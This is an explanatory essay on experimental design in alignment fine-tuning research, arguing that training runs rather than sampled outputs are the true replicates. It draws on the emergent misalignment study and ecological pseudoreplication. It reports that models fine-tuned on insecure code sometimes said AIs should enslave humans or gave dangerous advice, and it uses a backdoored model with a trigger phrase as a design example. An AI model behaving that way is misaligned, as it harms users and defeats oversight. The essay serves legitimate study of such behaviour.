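# Training Runs or Sampled Outputs: What Counts as a Replicate in Alignment Fine-Tuning Experiments

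## How an alignment fine-tuning experiment produces its data

Alignment research asks whether AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. In one standard experiment, researchers train a finished language model a little further on chosen data, which is called fine-tuning, and then ask it questions to see whether its behaviour has changed. They use this method, for example, to find out whether flawed data makes a model behave badly.

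An alignment fine-tuning experiment produces trained models and a much larger number of answers from them. A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure. It yields one set of model weights, and many studies have only a handful of runs. Each trained model can then answer any number of questions, so a study with three models may easily have thousands of answers. This can lead researchers to compute error bars over the answers instead of the models.

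In statistics, a replicate is an independent repetition of the thing under study, so the number of replicates in an experiment depends on the claim. If the claim is about how often one trained model misbehaves, thousands of sampled answers can be thousands of replicates. The claim that training on insecure code makes GPT-4o misaligned is about a recipe, which is everything about the training except its random choices, including the base model, data, method and settings. For that claim, the same answers can amount to a single replicate. A claim about language models in general also covers base models and datasets that nobody tried.

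### From recipe to judge score

A language model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning shows the model examples in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the example responses more probable. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α is a scaling constant.

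A LoRA adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it corrects. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines, has internal vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a square matrix of that width holds about 26 million weights. At rank 32, the two adapter matrices together hold 327,680, or 1.25% as many. Rank 32 with α = 64 is a common choice in this literature. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) uses these settings with a variant of LoRA that scales the correction slightly differently.

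Training is partly random. In the usual set-up, B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins identical to the original. A starts at small random values, which partly determine the direction in which the model then changes. The order of the training examples is also random. A number called the seed fixes both. Running the same recipe with two seeds produces two models with different weights, which may or may not behave nearly the same.

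Chance also affects the trained model's responses, each of which is one sampled output. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software always takes the most probable token at temperature 0 and draws at random from the unmodified probabilities at temperature 1. Most experiments of this kind use temperature 1, so the same model can give a harmless response to a prompt one time and an alarming response the next.

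Another language model, called the judge, usually then scores the outputs, because there are thousands of them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a typical pipeline. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 in two separate calls, one for alignment and one for coherence, meaning whether the text is intelligible. In the alignment call, it can return a label instead of a score if the answer is only code or a plain refusal. The evaluation discards the labeled answers. It also discards answers that score below 50 for coherence, so that gibberish isn't counted as misaligned. A remaining answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30.

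Other groups use roughly these thresholds with a different judge. For instance, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The misalignment rate also depends on the denominator. If 100 answers include 10 misaligned ones and 20 incoherent ones, the rate is 10% of all answers or 12.5% of the coherent ones.

The data therefore have several layers. Researchers train several models from one recipe, sample several outputs from each model for each prompt, and collect one or more judge scores for each output. Prompts are crossed with runs, since every run usually gets the same list. If a recipe has ten runs, and each of the ten models produces 100 outputs for each of eight prompts, the experiment yields 8,000 outputs. With two scores per output, the spreadsheet contains 16,000 scores.

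Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 completions several times at temperature 0, and 94% of the scores were identical every time. Counting repeated scores of one answer as separate answers would be an obvious mistake. The same mistake is much easier to make one or two layers up, with repeated answers to one prompt or answers to many prompts from one model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models, one fine-tuned on medical material, one on financial and one on sports, each answered 168 prompts eight times. This gave 1,344 answers per model, with misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. That is plenty of data for estimating how misaligned these three models are, but a test of whether financial data does more damage than medical data has only one trained model on each side.

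### The emergent misalignment study

The best-known experiment of this type is *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and later in *Nature*. Most of the works above borrow its evaluation. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and, separately, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this spread from a narrow task to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

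An experiment needs something to compare with, and each condition in the comparison is called an arm. Alongside the insecure arm, Betley and colleagues trained three others:

- *secure*: the same requests, with sound code in reply.
- *educational-insecure*: the same insecure code, but the user now asks for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.
- *jailbroken*: a dataset, replicated from earlier work, in which the assistant goes along with harmful requests.

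The assistant messages in the educational arm match those in the insecure arm, so if models trained on the educational arm stay well behaved, the code alone can't be the cause of misbehavior in the insecure arm.

The paper's main result comes from asking each model eight open-ended questions at temperature 1. Among other things, the model had to say what it would do as ruler of the world, name its one wish, suggest dinner guests from history, and help someone who is bored. The insecure GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. The rate for the original GPT-4o was 0%, and none of the three control arms showed misaligned behaviour on these questions. The eight questions were chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the insecure models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time.

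Results differ a good deal from question to question. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the insecure model's average alignment score was 32 points below the secure model's on the wish question, but only 2 points below it on a question from someone who has had enough of her husband. An average over eight questions therefore depends partly on which eight are used.

According to the caption of Betley and colleagues' main figure, the 20% for the insecure arm aggregates 10 seeded training runs, each of the three control arms has 6, and the error bars are computed over runs. On the natural reading, each run contributes one rate per question, and the insecure arm's error bar reflects how much its ten rates vary. Sampling another thousand answers from each model would estimate that model's rate more precisely but would not increase the number of runs. Computing error bars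 over runs is right for a claim about the training recipe, and better than what much of the later work did.

The caption covers only GPT-4o and the eight selected questions, however. It gives no run counts for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, where the effect was much weaker, so its 28 runs shouldn't be taken as support for every number in the paper. The researchers also published the weights of one insecure Qwen model. One reader sampled eight answers from it, using a version of the questions formatted as code, and saw nothing wrong. A co-author replied that the rate for that version was only about 7% and advised drawing something like 100 samples per question. The advice was sound, since at that rate all eight answers will be clean about 56% of the time. But the extra samples measure only that one model, because everyone who downloads the weights is sampling the same training run.

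In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a March 2025 post, two of the authors warned that the strength of the effect differs between models "finetuned in the exactly same way, but with different seeds", and recommended training at least a couple of models for every set-up.

The *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article contains many statistical requests. One referee objected that the error bars were defined only in a footnote. Another wanted more prompts, a check of the judge against human readers, results at lower temperatures, and exact sample sizes with confidence intervals. No referee asked how many times the authors had trained each model, or whether the weaker results on other models would hold up with a new seed. They had less reason to ask because the headline comparison already had repeated runs. But a request for "exact N" is ambiguous in this kind of study,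 because N could be ten models or several thousand answers. The authors replied that the exact size of the effect mattered less than its existence, since the size varies with the model and the prompt.

### The price of a run and the price of an output

Researchers usually justify doing few runs and sampling many outputs by the cost of training. A single insecure-code run on GPT-4o, with one pass through the data in batches of four, cost about $32, according to the March 2025 post. If the control runs cost about the same, the 28 runs came to roughly $900. That is a noticeable expense for a graduate student, and a study with a dozen datasets would multiply it.

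Prices for open models are now far lower. Thinking Machines rents out LoRA fine-tuning through a service called Tinker and lists its rates in *Models & Pricing*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, costs $0.44 per million tokens for training and $0.60 for sampling. GPT-OSS-120B, which has 117 billion parameters, costs $0.737 for training and $0.84 for sampling, and Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion, costs $4.84 and $5.49. Sampling also carries a smaller charge for reading the prompt.

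The table below converts these into prices per run and per output. It assumes 6,000 training examples of 250 tokens each, prompts of 50 tokens and answers of 200. It also assumes that GPT-4o judges every answer in two calls of 500 tokens each, at the input price of $2.50 per million tokens listed on OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page. For GPT-4o as the fine-tuned model, the table uses the $32 run of 2025 and approximates the price of sampling with OpenAI's rates for the ordinary GPT-4.1, which are $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens.

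| Model | One run | One output | One output, judged | Judged outputs for the price of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.66 | $0.00013 | $0.0026 | about 250 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $1.11 | $0.00018 | $0.0027 | about 410 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $7.26 | $0.0012 | $0.0037 | about 2,000 |
| GPT-4o (2025 run price) | $32 | $0.0017 | $0.0042 | about 7,600 |

The figures are rough. GPT-OSS-120B always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its outputs will be longer than 200 tokens. The table also leaves out the researcher's time and failed runs.

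Still, the pattern is a bit surprising, because cost is a poor reason to train a small model only once. Generating an output is thousands of times cheaper than a training run, but each output must also be scored, and for small models the judge costs far more than the answer. Training Qwen3-8B once and judging 10,000 outputs costs about $27, and spreading the same 10,000 outputs over ten runs adds about $6. Cost is a decent reason to train GPT-4o only once, since nine extra runs at the 2025 price would add $288 to a bill of about $74.

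Cost is an even better excuse for running few seeds in reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones. In its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, OpenAI sets the price for its o4-mini model at $100 per hour of training. OpenAI also states on its *Flagship models* page that fine-tuning is closed to new users, so a newcomer who doubts the GPT-4o result cannot repeat the fine-tuning with another seed, even if they can pay for it.

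Suppose Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned only one model on insecure code and sampled 10,000 answers from it. If 20% of the answers were misaligned, the textbook standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 19.2% to 20.8%. We would know that model's rate precisely but would know little about the next model trained the same way. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and asked the same eight questions, they classed 7.5% of the answers as misaligned, against 0.2% for the secure model. The gap between 20% and 7.5% might be due to differences in judging, a change inside OpenAI's service, or the random seed.

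## The experimental unit and pseudoreplication

Statisticians decide what counts as a replicate by identifying the experimental unit, the smallest thing to which the experimenter independently applies a treatment. The treatment is whatever differs between the arms. The unit of observation, which is what the experimenter measures, is often smaller. Suppose a school district introduces a new way of teaching arithmetic in some classrooms and then tests every child. The classroom is the experimental unit because the district assigned the method to whole classrooms, even though it observes individual children. Thirty children in one classroom share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores are thirty measurements of a single trial of the method.

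The important word in the definition is "independently". Two classrooms meet this condition because the district could have given them different methods, and a bad teacher in one does not affect children in the other. Two children in the same room had to get the same method, and a bad teacher affects them both.

### Leaf bags and beetles

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named the error of mixing up the two units pseudoreplication and defined it as "testing for treatment effects with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of chance variation that a significance test compares with the effect. To test a teaching method, we need an error term that measures how much classrooms differ by chance, not how much scores vary within one room.

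In one of his examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates under 1 metre and 10 metres of lake water. She fills sixteen nylon bags with leaves and puts eight at a single spot at each depth. A month later she weighs what is left and runs a t-test. If the result is significant, she has evidence that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The experimental units are the spots where she puts the bags, which only serve to measure decomposition there.

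Another example shows how taking more samples can raise the false-positive rate. One half of a field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50, and Hurlbert assumes a standard deviation of 8 beetles within each half. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, counts the beetles in some one-metre squares in each half, and tests the difference at the 5% level. The test finds a false effect 6% of the time with 3 squares per half, 9% with 10, 16% with 30, about 42% with 100 and about 86% with 300. The rate rises because counting more squares makes the test better at detecting the difference that existed before spraying. If the researcher instead divides the field into small plots and randomly chooses which to spray, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

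Hurlbert reviewed 176 ecological field experiments published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

Laboratory biologists make the same distinction in different words. Vaux, Fidler and Cumming (2012), in *Replicates and repeats*, contrast replicate samples with independent repeats of the whole experiment. They hold that replicates are useful for checking the measurement but cannot properly test a scientific hypothesis. The terms are confusing because a biologist's repeat is what a statistician calls a replicate. Bell (2016), in an editorial also called *Replicates and repeats*, opens with a case in which researchers report raised levels of three proteins in mice with one gene disabled, with n = 7 for each protein. This would be decent evidence if n counted the mice in each group, but if it counted samples from a single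 mouse, the researchers would only have measured that mouse carefully.

Pseudoreplication also occurs in computer science. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports n = 1,000,000, even though the student has observed one experimental unit a million times. Krishnamachari's rule is to find the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions, which in simulation studies is usually the seed.

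### Why a test of a recipe needs several runs

For fine-tuning, the argument goes as follows:

1. In a comparison of training recipes, the treatment is the training data or the training method.
2. The researcher applies that treatment once per run.
3. All outputs of one run come from the same weights, so they share whatever that run happened to learn.
4. A test of the treatment therefore has to compare the difference between arms with the variation between runs in the same arm.

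The first premise is true by definition for a claim about a recipe, but not for every claim someone might make from the same data.

A training run on 6,000 examples applies the treatment once, not 6,000 times, because each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, and the examples have no separate outcomes to compare.

The third premise is partly empirical. Outputs from one run share the same weights, but this matters only if another seed would have produced a model that behaves differently. If all seeds gave practically the same model, answers from one run would be as good as answers from many. How much runs differ depends on the training recipe and the measure.

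If the premises hold, an experiment with one run per arm gives no information about how much runs within an arm vary, which is needed to compare the arms. In the circuit study described earlier, the misalignment rates of the medical and financial models differed by about eight points. A test that treats their answers as independent gives a p-value below 0.0001. But two models trained on the same medical data with different seeds might also differ by eight points, and the same test on their answers would then give an equally significant result.

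Fine-tuning does have one advantage over field ecology, where, as Hurlbert points out, no two lakes or fields are ever identical. Two copies of Qwen are identical to the last bit. If a researcher trains both with the same seed on deterministic hardware, any difference between the resulting models must be due to the data.

Matching the seed in a single pair of runs is of limited help, because almost any change to the data changes the weights. Replacing one of the 6,000 examples with a harmless paraphrase would change the model slightly, and with enough samples the researcher could detect any resulting shift in its misalignment rate. The interesting claim is that insecure code pushes models towards misalignment across seeds, and a single matched pair can't show that. *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a tutorial by Hermann, Hu and Mozer, distinguishes fixed, random and constant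 factors. Fixed factors are those an experiment sets out to compare. Random factors, such as the initial weights, are those over which its conclusions should generalise. Constant factors are those the experimenter holds still and draws no conclusions about. The tutorial recommends matching seeds across conditions, but as a way to make a comparison over several seeds more precise.

Running several seeds doesn't help if the analysis ignores them. Hurlbert calls this sacrificial pseudoreplication, and illustrates it with an invented study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, using two plots with foxes and two without. In one pair of plots, 63% and 56% of the captured voles are male, and in the other pair 60% and 43%. Pooling the voles within each pair gives 61% against 44%, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. But 227 of the 303 voles come from the plot with 43% males.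 Averaging the two plots in each pair gives 59.5% and 51.5%, and a t-test on the four plots gives a p-value of about 0.48. Pooling the answers from three seeds per arm in a fine-tuning study is the same mistake, because one odd seed can then produce the whole result.

His remedy is to compute one number per experimental unit, here one misalignment rate per training run, and to run the test on those numbers. Sampling more outputs per run therefore adds no degrees of freedom to the test.

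Researchers don't always need to repeat each condition, though. The abstract of Hurlbert's 1984 paper implied that nobody could validly test an unreplicated treatment, but he admitted that this was a mistake in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, his reply to a critic twenty years later. If the treatment comes in doses, one unit per dose can be enough. A researcher could train eight models, one each on data with 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 70% insecure code, and fit a straight line to their misalignment rates. The scatter of the models around the line estimates the variation between runs. If the true relationship is curved, the scatter overstates that variation, which makes the test conservative. A factorial experiment with one run for every combination of two treatments allows a similar test, which uses the interaction between the treatments as its error term. Both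 designs still need several runs in total.

### How the unit changes with the treatment

The experimental unit isn't always the training run. It depends on what the researcher varies and on the claim she wants to make.

*Two system prompts on one fixed model.* A researcher might ask whether a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that urges honesty lowers one model's misalignment rate. The software inserts the prompt afresh in every conversation, and no conversation affects the next, so the conversation is the experimental unit and thousands of outputs are thousands of replicates. If the conclusion is supposed to hold for questions outside the test set, the questions need to vary too, because a thousand answers to each of eight questions still sample only eight questions. If the conclusion is that such prompts help models fine-tuned on insecure code, the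 researcher is generalising over training runs and needs several of them.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent replicates, because each one inherits the training behind the earlier ones. Counting ten of them as ten models is the same mistake as visiting one pond on ten dates and counting ten ponds, which Hurlbert calls temporal pseudoreplication. Checkpoints are excellent for describing how misbehaviour develops within a run. To learn whether it typically appears late in training, a researcher needs checkpoints from several runs and should treat each run's whole history as one observation. For the same reason, checkpoints can't replace the separately trained models in the dose experiment.

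If GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all score the same adapter's answers and agree that it is misaligned, we can worry less about the peculiarities of any one judge. But the sample size for a claim about the training data is still one, because there is only one adapter. If the question is instead whether Gemini scores more harshly than GPT-4o, the judge is the treatment and the answers are the units, because the researcher can send each answer to both judges. One adapter can then supply plenty of units, at least for conclusions about the kind of answers it writes.

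When only the last stage of a pipeline is repeated, the experiment has what agricultural statisticians call a split-plot design. In a split-plot design, the experimenter applies one treatment to large areas, called whole plots, and another to smaller subplots inside them. Each treatment then has its own experimental unit and its own error term.

R. A. Fisher, who founded the modern theory of experimental design, made this mistake himself. Hurlbert describes a potato experiment that Fisher analysed in 1923, with twelve varieties, three kinds of potassium fertiliser, and farmyard manure on one half of the field only. The varieties and fertilisers were spread over many plots in both halves, but each manure level had only one half-field. Fisher still ran a significance test for manure, and found no effect. He soon noticed the mistake, and when he used the data in his 1925 textbook, he analysed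 only the manured half and did not mention the other.

Suppose a team trains a model to carry a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, and then tries two kinds of safety training on it with ten seeds each. The ten runs per arm are true replicates for comparing the two kinds of safety training on that model. If the team also installs the backdoor in two different ways, once each, to find out which makes it harder to remove, that comparison has only one unit per arm, however many times the team runs the safety training.

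Nearly every fine-tuning study has this structure, because researchers rarely repeat pretraining. Ten runs on Qwen2.5-Coder share one pretrained model, just as ten subplots share one field. New seeds can therefore support a claim about a fine-tuning recipe but not one about language models in general.

Shared data create a similar problem. Hurlbert describes an experiment in which all the treated aquaria use one water system and all the control aquaria use another, so a single contamination affects every tank in one arm. Likewise, if ten insecure-code runs use the same 6,000 examples, a quirk in that dataset will affect all ten.

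When a released model is itself the object of interest, sampled outputs are the right replicates, as long as the prompts resemble the ones users actually send. For example, an evaluator measuring how often a deployed chatbot gives dangerous medical advice applies no training treatment, and she wants to know about the same weights that every user gets. She can also compare two released models this way and conclude that one is safer. But if she attributes the difference to some feature of how a company trained its model, she is making a claim about training recipes with only one run on each side.

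### Is pseudoreplication a pseudo-issue?

Hurlbert's paper was very influential, but some ecologists came to think it did harm. Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argued that the term "pseudoreplication" unfairly stigmatises a reasonable way to study large systems. He argued partly that we may learn nothing about a landscape from a well-replicated experiment in small enclosures, so if we can manipulate only one landscape, we should do that.

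He also argued on logical grounds that a scientific prediction about all systems of some kind must hold for any one of them. It should therefore be enough to pick two systems and randomly assign one to treatment and the other to control, unless the predicted effect is so weak that background noise could hide it. In his view, replication can come later, when other people run similar experiments and someone combines the results in a meta-analysis.

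Hurlbert replied that much of this was irrelevant. Pseudoreplication is an error of analysis, so an experiment without replicates doesn't involve it until someone computes a p-value from the wrong variation. His original paper had praised unreplicated studies that had convincing effects and used few significance tests, such as the Canadian experiments in which researchers fertilised whole lakes.

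He also answered the argument from logic. Two units always differ somehow, so with enough measurements per unit, a test between one treated and one control unit is almost certain to be significant even if the treatment does nothing. The difference will be in the predicted direction half the time, so a worthless theory would have an even chance of passing the test.

I think Hurlbert is clearly right about significance tests, and Oksanen largely conceded this. In *The devil lies in details*, Oksanen accepted that the label "pseudoreplication" is fair when researchers present such contrasts as statistically demonstrated effects. He still defended experiments that produce large changes that would otherwise be very unlikely, and suggested calling them "experimental events" if their design is imperfect.

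Oksanen's argument from scale applies to pretraining a frontier model, which is about as hard to repeat as fertilising a large lake, but not to a LoRA run on Qwen3-8B that costs 66 cents. The argument from logic suits claims that something can happen, for which one clear case may be enough. Most fine-tuning papers instead report rates or rankings, which aren't statements about every run.

His point about large effects is better. If fine-tuning on insecure code takes a model from 0% to 20% misaligned answers, seed noise is not a very plausible explanation. But the effect has to be large compared with the normal variation between runs, which someone has to measure. Oksanen discusses repeating only the control when the treatment is expensive. If the one treated unit falls far outside the range of the controls, the treatment probably had an effect. He admits that this can't distinguish a treatment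 that raises the average from one that increases the spread, in which case the treated unit may have landed at the high end by chance. This could be true of emergent misalignment, since the control runs showed none and the strength of the effect differs between insecure runs. A test based only on ranks also can't provide strong evidence with so few units. With six controls and one treated run, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/7.

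Leaving replication to later studies works less well. Hurlbert doubted that a meta-analysis could make up for noisy estimates. In fine-tuning, different groups also tend to change the judge and the software along with the seed, so combining the two insecure-code results for GPT-4o, for example, would not isolate the effect of the seed.

Oksanen also objected that every treatment has unintended effects. A fence that keeps out grazing animals, for example, also changes how the snow settles. He concluded that by Hurlbert's standards all experiments are pseudoreplicated to some degree. Hurlbert considered this a separate problem, to be solved with better controls, such as injecting saline into the mice that don't get the drug. The secure-code arm in the emergent misalignment study is this kind of control, and the study would need it no matter how many seeds it used.

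Eight years after Oksanen's first paper, Schank and Koehnle complained in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that Hurlbert's idea had become a doctrine for accepting or rejecting manuscripts, and that hardly anyone had examined it critically. Coss (2009) agreed, arguing in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses* that Hurlbert's claims about which observations are independent are hypotheses that researchers should check against data. Reducing each unit to its average also discards information about the variation within it, as critics objected, but this matters little for testing a treatment, since Hurlbert had already noted that more elaborate nested analyses have no more power to detect treatment effects.

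Coss's point applies even better to trained models than to animals, because a researcher can train the same small recipe twenty times and see how much the results vary. If they barely vary, she can treat outputs from one run almost as if they came from many, at least for that recipe and that measure. But she can't learn this from a single run, and checking two runs is not much better. Hurlbert criticises several textbooks for in effect advising researchers to pool their data whenever a test finds no significant difference between units. With few answers per model, such a test will often miss a real difference, and even two runs that do behave alike are weak evidence of how a third will behave.

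## What additional samples do and do not reduce

Suppose a researcher trains J models with one recipe, gives each of them the same Q prompts, and samples M outputs per prompt. A judge scores each output 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if it isn't, and the average of all the scores is the arm's misalignment rate. Four kinds of chance variation affect this average:

- *Runs.* Some seeds produce a more misaligned model than others. R is the between-run variance, meaning the variance of the models' true rates. A model's true rate is the one it would show over endless outputs and endless prompts of the same kind.
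- *Prompts.* Some prompts draw more misaligned answers than others, whichever model answers them. P is the variance between prompts.
- *Run-by-prompt interaction.* One model may go wrong mostly when asked for a wish, and another, trained the same way, mostly when asked for dinner guests. X is the variance of these peculiarities.
- *Outputs.* The same model gives different answers to the same prompt. S is the variance among them.

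Each score is the recipe's average rate plus one deviation of each kind. The J models contribute J separate run deviations, and averaging J independent quantities divides their variance by J. There are also Q prompt deviations, JQ interaction deviations (one for each pairing of a run with a prompt) and JQM output deviations. The four kinds are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Variance of the arm's mean = R/J + P/Q + X/(JQ) + S/(JQM)

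Sampling more outputs per prompt increases M, which shrinks only the last term. Adding prompts shrinks every term except R/J, which shrinks only with more training runs.

The table below gives an example with an average rate of 20%. It assumes standard deviations of 5 percentage points between runs, 15 between prompts and 8 for the interaction, which are illustrative guesses. A score that is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0 has a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance from outputs is this total minus the variance from the other three sources. The four middle columns are in squared percentage points.

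| Design | Run term | Prompt term | Interaction term | Output term | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 8 prompts, 100 outputs each | 25 | 28.1 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 7.9 points |
| 1 run, 8 prompts, 1,000 outputs each | 25 | 28.1 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 points |
| 1 run, 80 prompts, 10 outputs each | 25 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.5 points |
| 10 runs, 8 prompts, 10 outputs each | 2.5 | 28.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.7 points |
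| 10 runs, 80 prompts, 1 output each | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 points |

Multiplying the number of outputs by ten barely changes the standard error, because the output term was already tiny. Spreading the original 800 outputs over ten runs and 80 prompts cuts the standard error by two thirds.

The prompt term P matters less when two arms answer the same prompts, because a provocative question raises both rates and P largely cancels out of the difference. Some prompt variation remains if the treatment affects some prompts more than others, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment. A researcher who only makes a claim about eight particular questions can ignore that variation too, but she can't ignore the interaction between run and prompt. Over those eight questions, the rates of models trained the same way have a variance of R + X/8, which only more runs can average out.

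*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language model evaluations, advises against sampling at temperature 0 to remove the output term, because this can increase the variance between questions. If the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0 every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also changes what the researcher measures, because a prompt that gets a misaligned answer one time in five may never get one at temperature 0.

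### One run gives no estimate of the run term

With one run in an arm, every score contains the same run deviation. If the arm shows a rate of 20%, the recipe may average 20% and have produced a typical model, or it may average 15% and have produced one that is 5 points worse than usual. Both possibilities imply the same distribution of outputs, so no number of outputs can distinguish them. The usual estimate of R sums the runs' squared deviations from their average and divides by J − 1, which gives zero divided by zero when there is only one run.

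More sophisticated formulas can't estimate the variation between runs from a single run. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text. The formula adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster, squares each total, and uses the sum of those squares. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A researcher could use the same formula with runs as the clusters. If an arm has only one run, however, the overall mean is that run's mean, so the deviations add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of practically zero, even though another seed might give a different result.

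Saved checkpoints are a common substitute for repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of noise in language model benchmarks, defines seed noise as the standard deviation across several training runs, after averaging the last few checkpoints of each. It treats this as too expensive to measure for large models and instead uses the variation among the final checkpoints of one run. That variation mostly reflects how much a model's score fluctuates from step to step. It could still be a useful proxy for seed noise if recipes with larger fluctuations also vary more between seeds, but establishing that requires repeated runs.

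### The design effect and the effective sample size

Survey statisticians use the correlation between observations to work out how much information a sample provides. Suppose a researcher samples m outputs from one model and draws a new prompt for each, so that differences between prompts count as variation among outputs. Let V be the total variance of one score. Any two outputs from the same run share that run's deviation from the overall mean, so their covariance is R, the variance between runs, and their correlation is ρ = R/V. This intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between runs.

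The variance of the average of m scores is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by m². There are m variances of size V and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρV, which gives

Variance of the average = (V/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

V/m is the variance that the mean of m independent outputs would have. Correlation multiplies this variance by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which approaches 1/ρ as m grows and never exceeds it. With J runs, the limit is J/ρ.

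For a misalignment rate of 20% and a between-run standard deviation of 5 points, R is 0.05² = 0.0025 and V is 0.16, so ρ, the share of variance that lies between runs, is about 0.016. Even though this share is small, 10,000 outputs from one run estimate the recipe's misalignment rate no more precisely than 1/ρ = 64 outputs that each come from a separately trained model. The textbook 95% interval is 19.2% to 20.8%, but the interval for the recipe should be about 10% to 30%. A researcher needs an estimate of R from another source to calculate the wider interval.

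Even a small ρ can make the textbook standard error much too small, because the design effect multiplies ρ by m. Suppose two arms have one run each and the treatment has no effect. The true standard error of the difference between them is then the textbook one multiplied by the square root of the design effect. A researcher who tests at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis whenever the difference exceeds 1.96 textbook standard errors, and we can use the normal distribution to calculate how often that happens. The last column repeats the calculation for a recipe whose runs differ much less, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

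| Outputs per arm | Design effect | Effective sample size | False positives, runs differ by 5 points | False positives, runs differ by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 39 | 22% | 6% |
| 500 | 8.8 | 57 | 51% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 32 | 62 | 73% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 157 | 64 | 88% | 47% |

The same thing happened in Hurlbert's beetle field, where counting more squares made a useless herbicide look effective. With 10,000 outputs per arm, a between-run standard deviation of 1 point, which few researchers would worry about, leads to a false positive nearly half the time.

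Pooling the outputs of several runs has a similar effect. With ten runs per arm, 1,000 outputs from each and a between-run standard deviation of 5 points, the arm's mean is more precise. But the textbook standard error for 10,000 pooled outputs is still too small by a factor of four, because the design effect depends on the number of outputs per run, not the number of runs. As a result, the test rejects the null hypothesis 63% of the time.

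### Twenty-five copies of an image generator

Few studies have trained enough copies of one model to measure the run term well. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) did so for image generators in *The FID Lottery*, training the same network 25 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a new seed each time. They then scored every network ten times, with a new sampling seed for each score. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs and is lower when the two are more alike.

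The average scores of the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.438, while the ten scores of a single network typically had a standard deviation of 0.137. Each network's average includes a little sampling noise, and removing it leaves a standard deviation of 0.436 between runs. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.436²/(0.436² + 0.137²), or about 0.91. At that correlation, resampling one network any number of times gives the equivalent of at most 1.1 independent evaluations.

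This correlation is much higher than the 0.016 in the misalignment example because each FID score averages over 50,000 images, while each misalignment score covers one answer. If we treated the misalignment rate over 10,000 answers as a single observation, its intraclass correlation would be about 0.99. The value of ρ therefore means little unless we know how many outputs each observation covers.

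With ten scores per network, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.91 = 9.2, so the 250 scores are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Treating all 250 as independent would give a 95% interval of ±0.06 around the average FID of 34.74. Dufour and colleagues computed their interval from the 25 network averages and got ±0.18, which is three times as wide and matches the factor of √9.2 ≈ 3 expected from the design effect.

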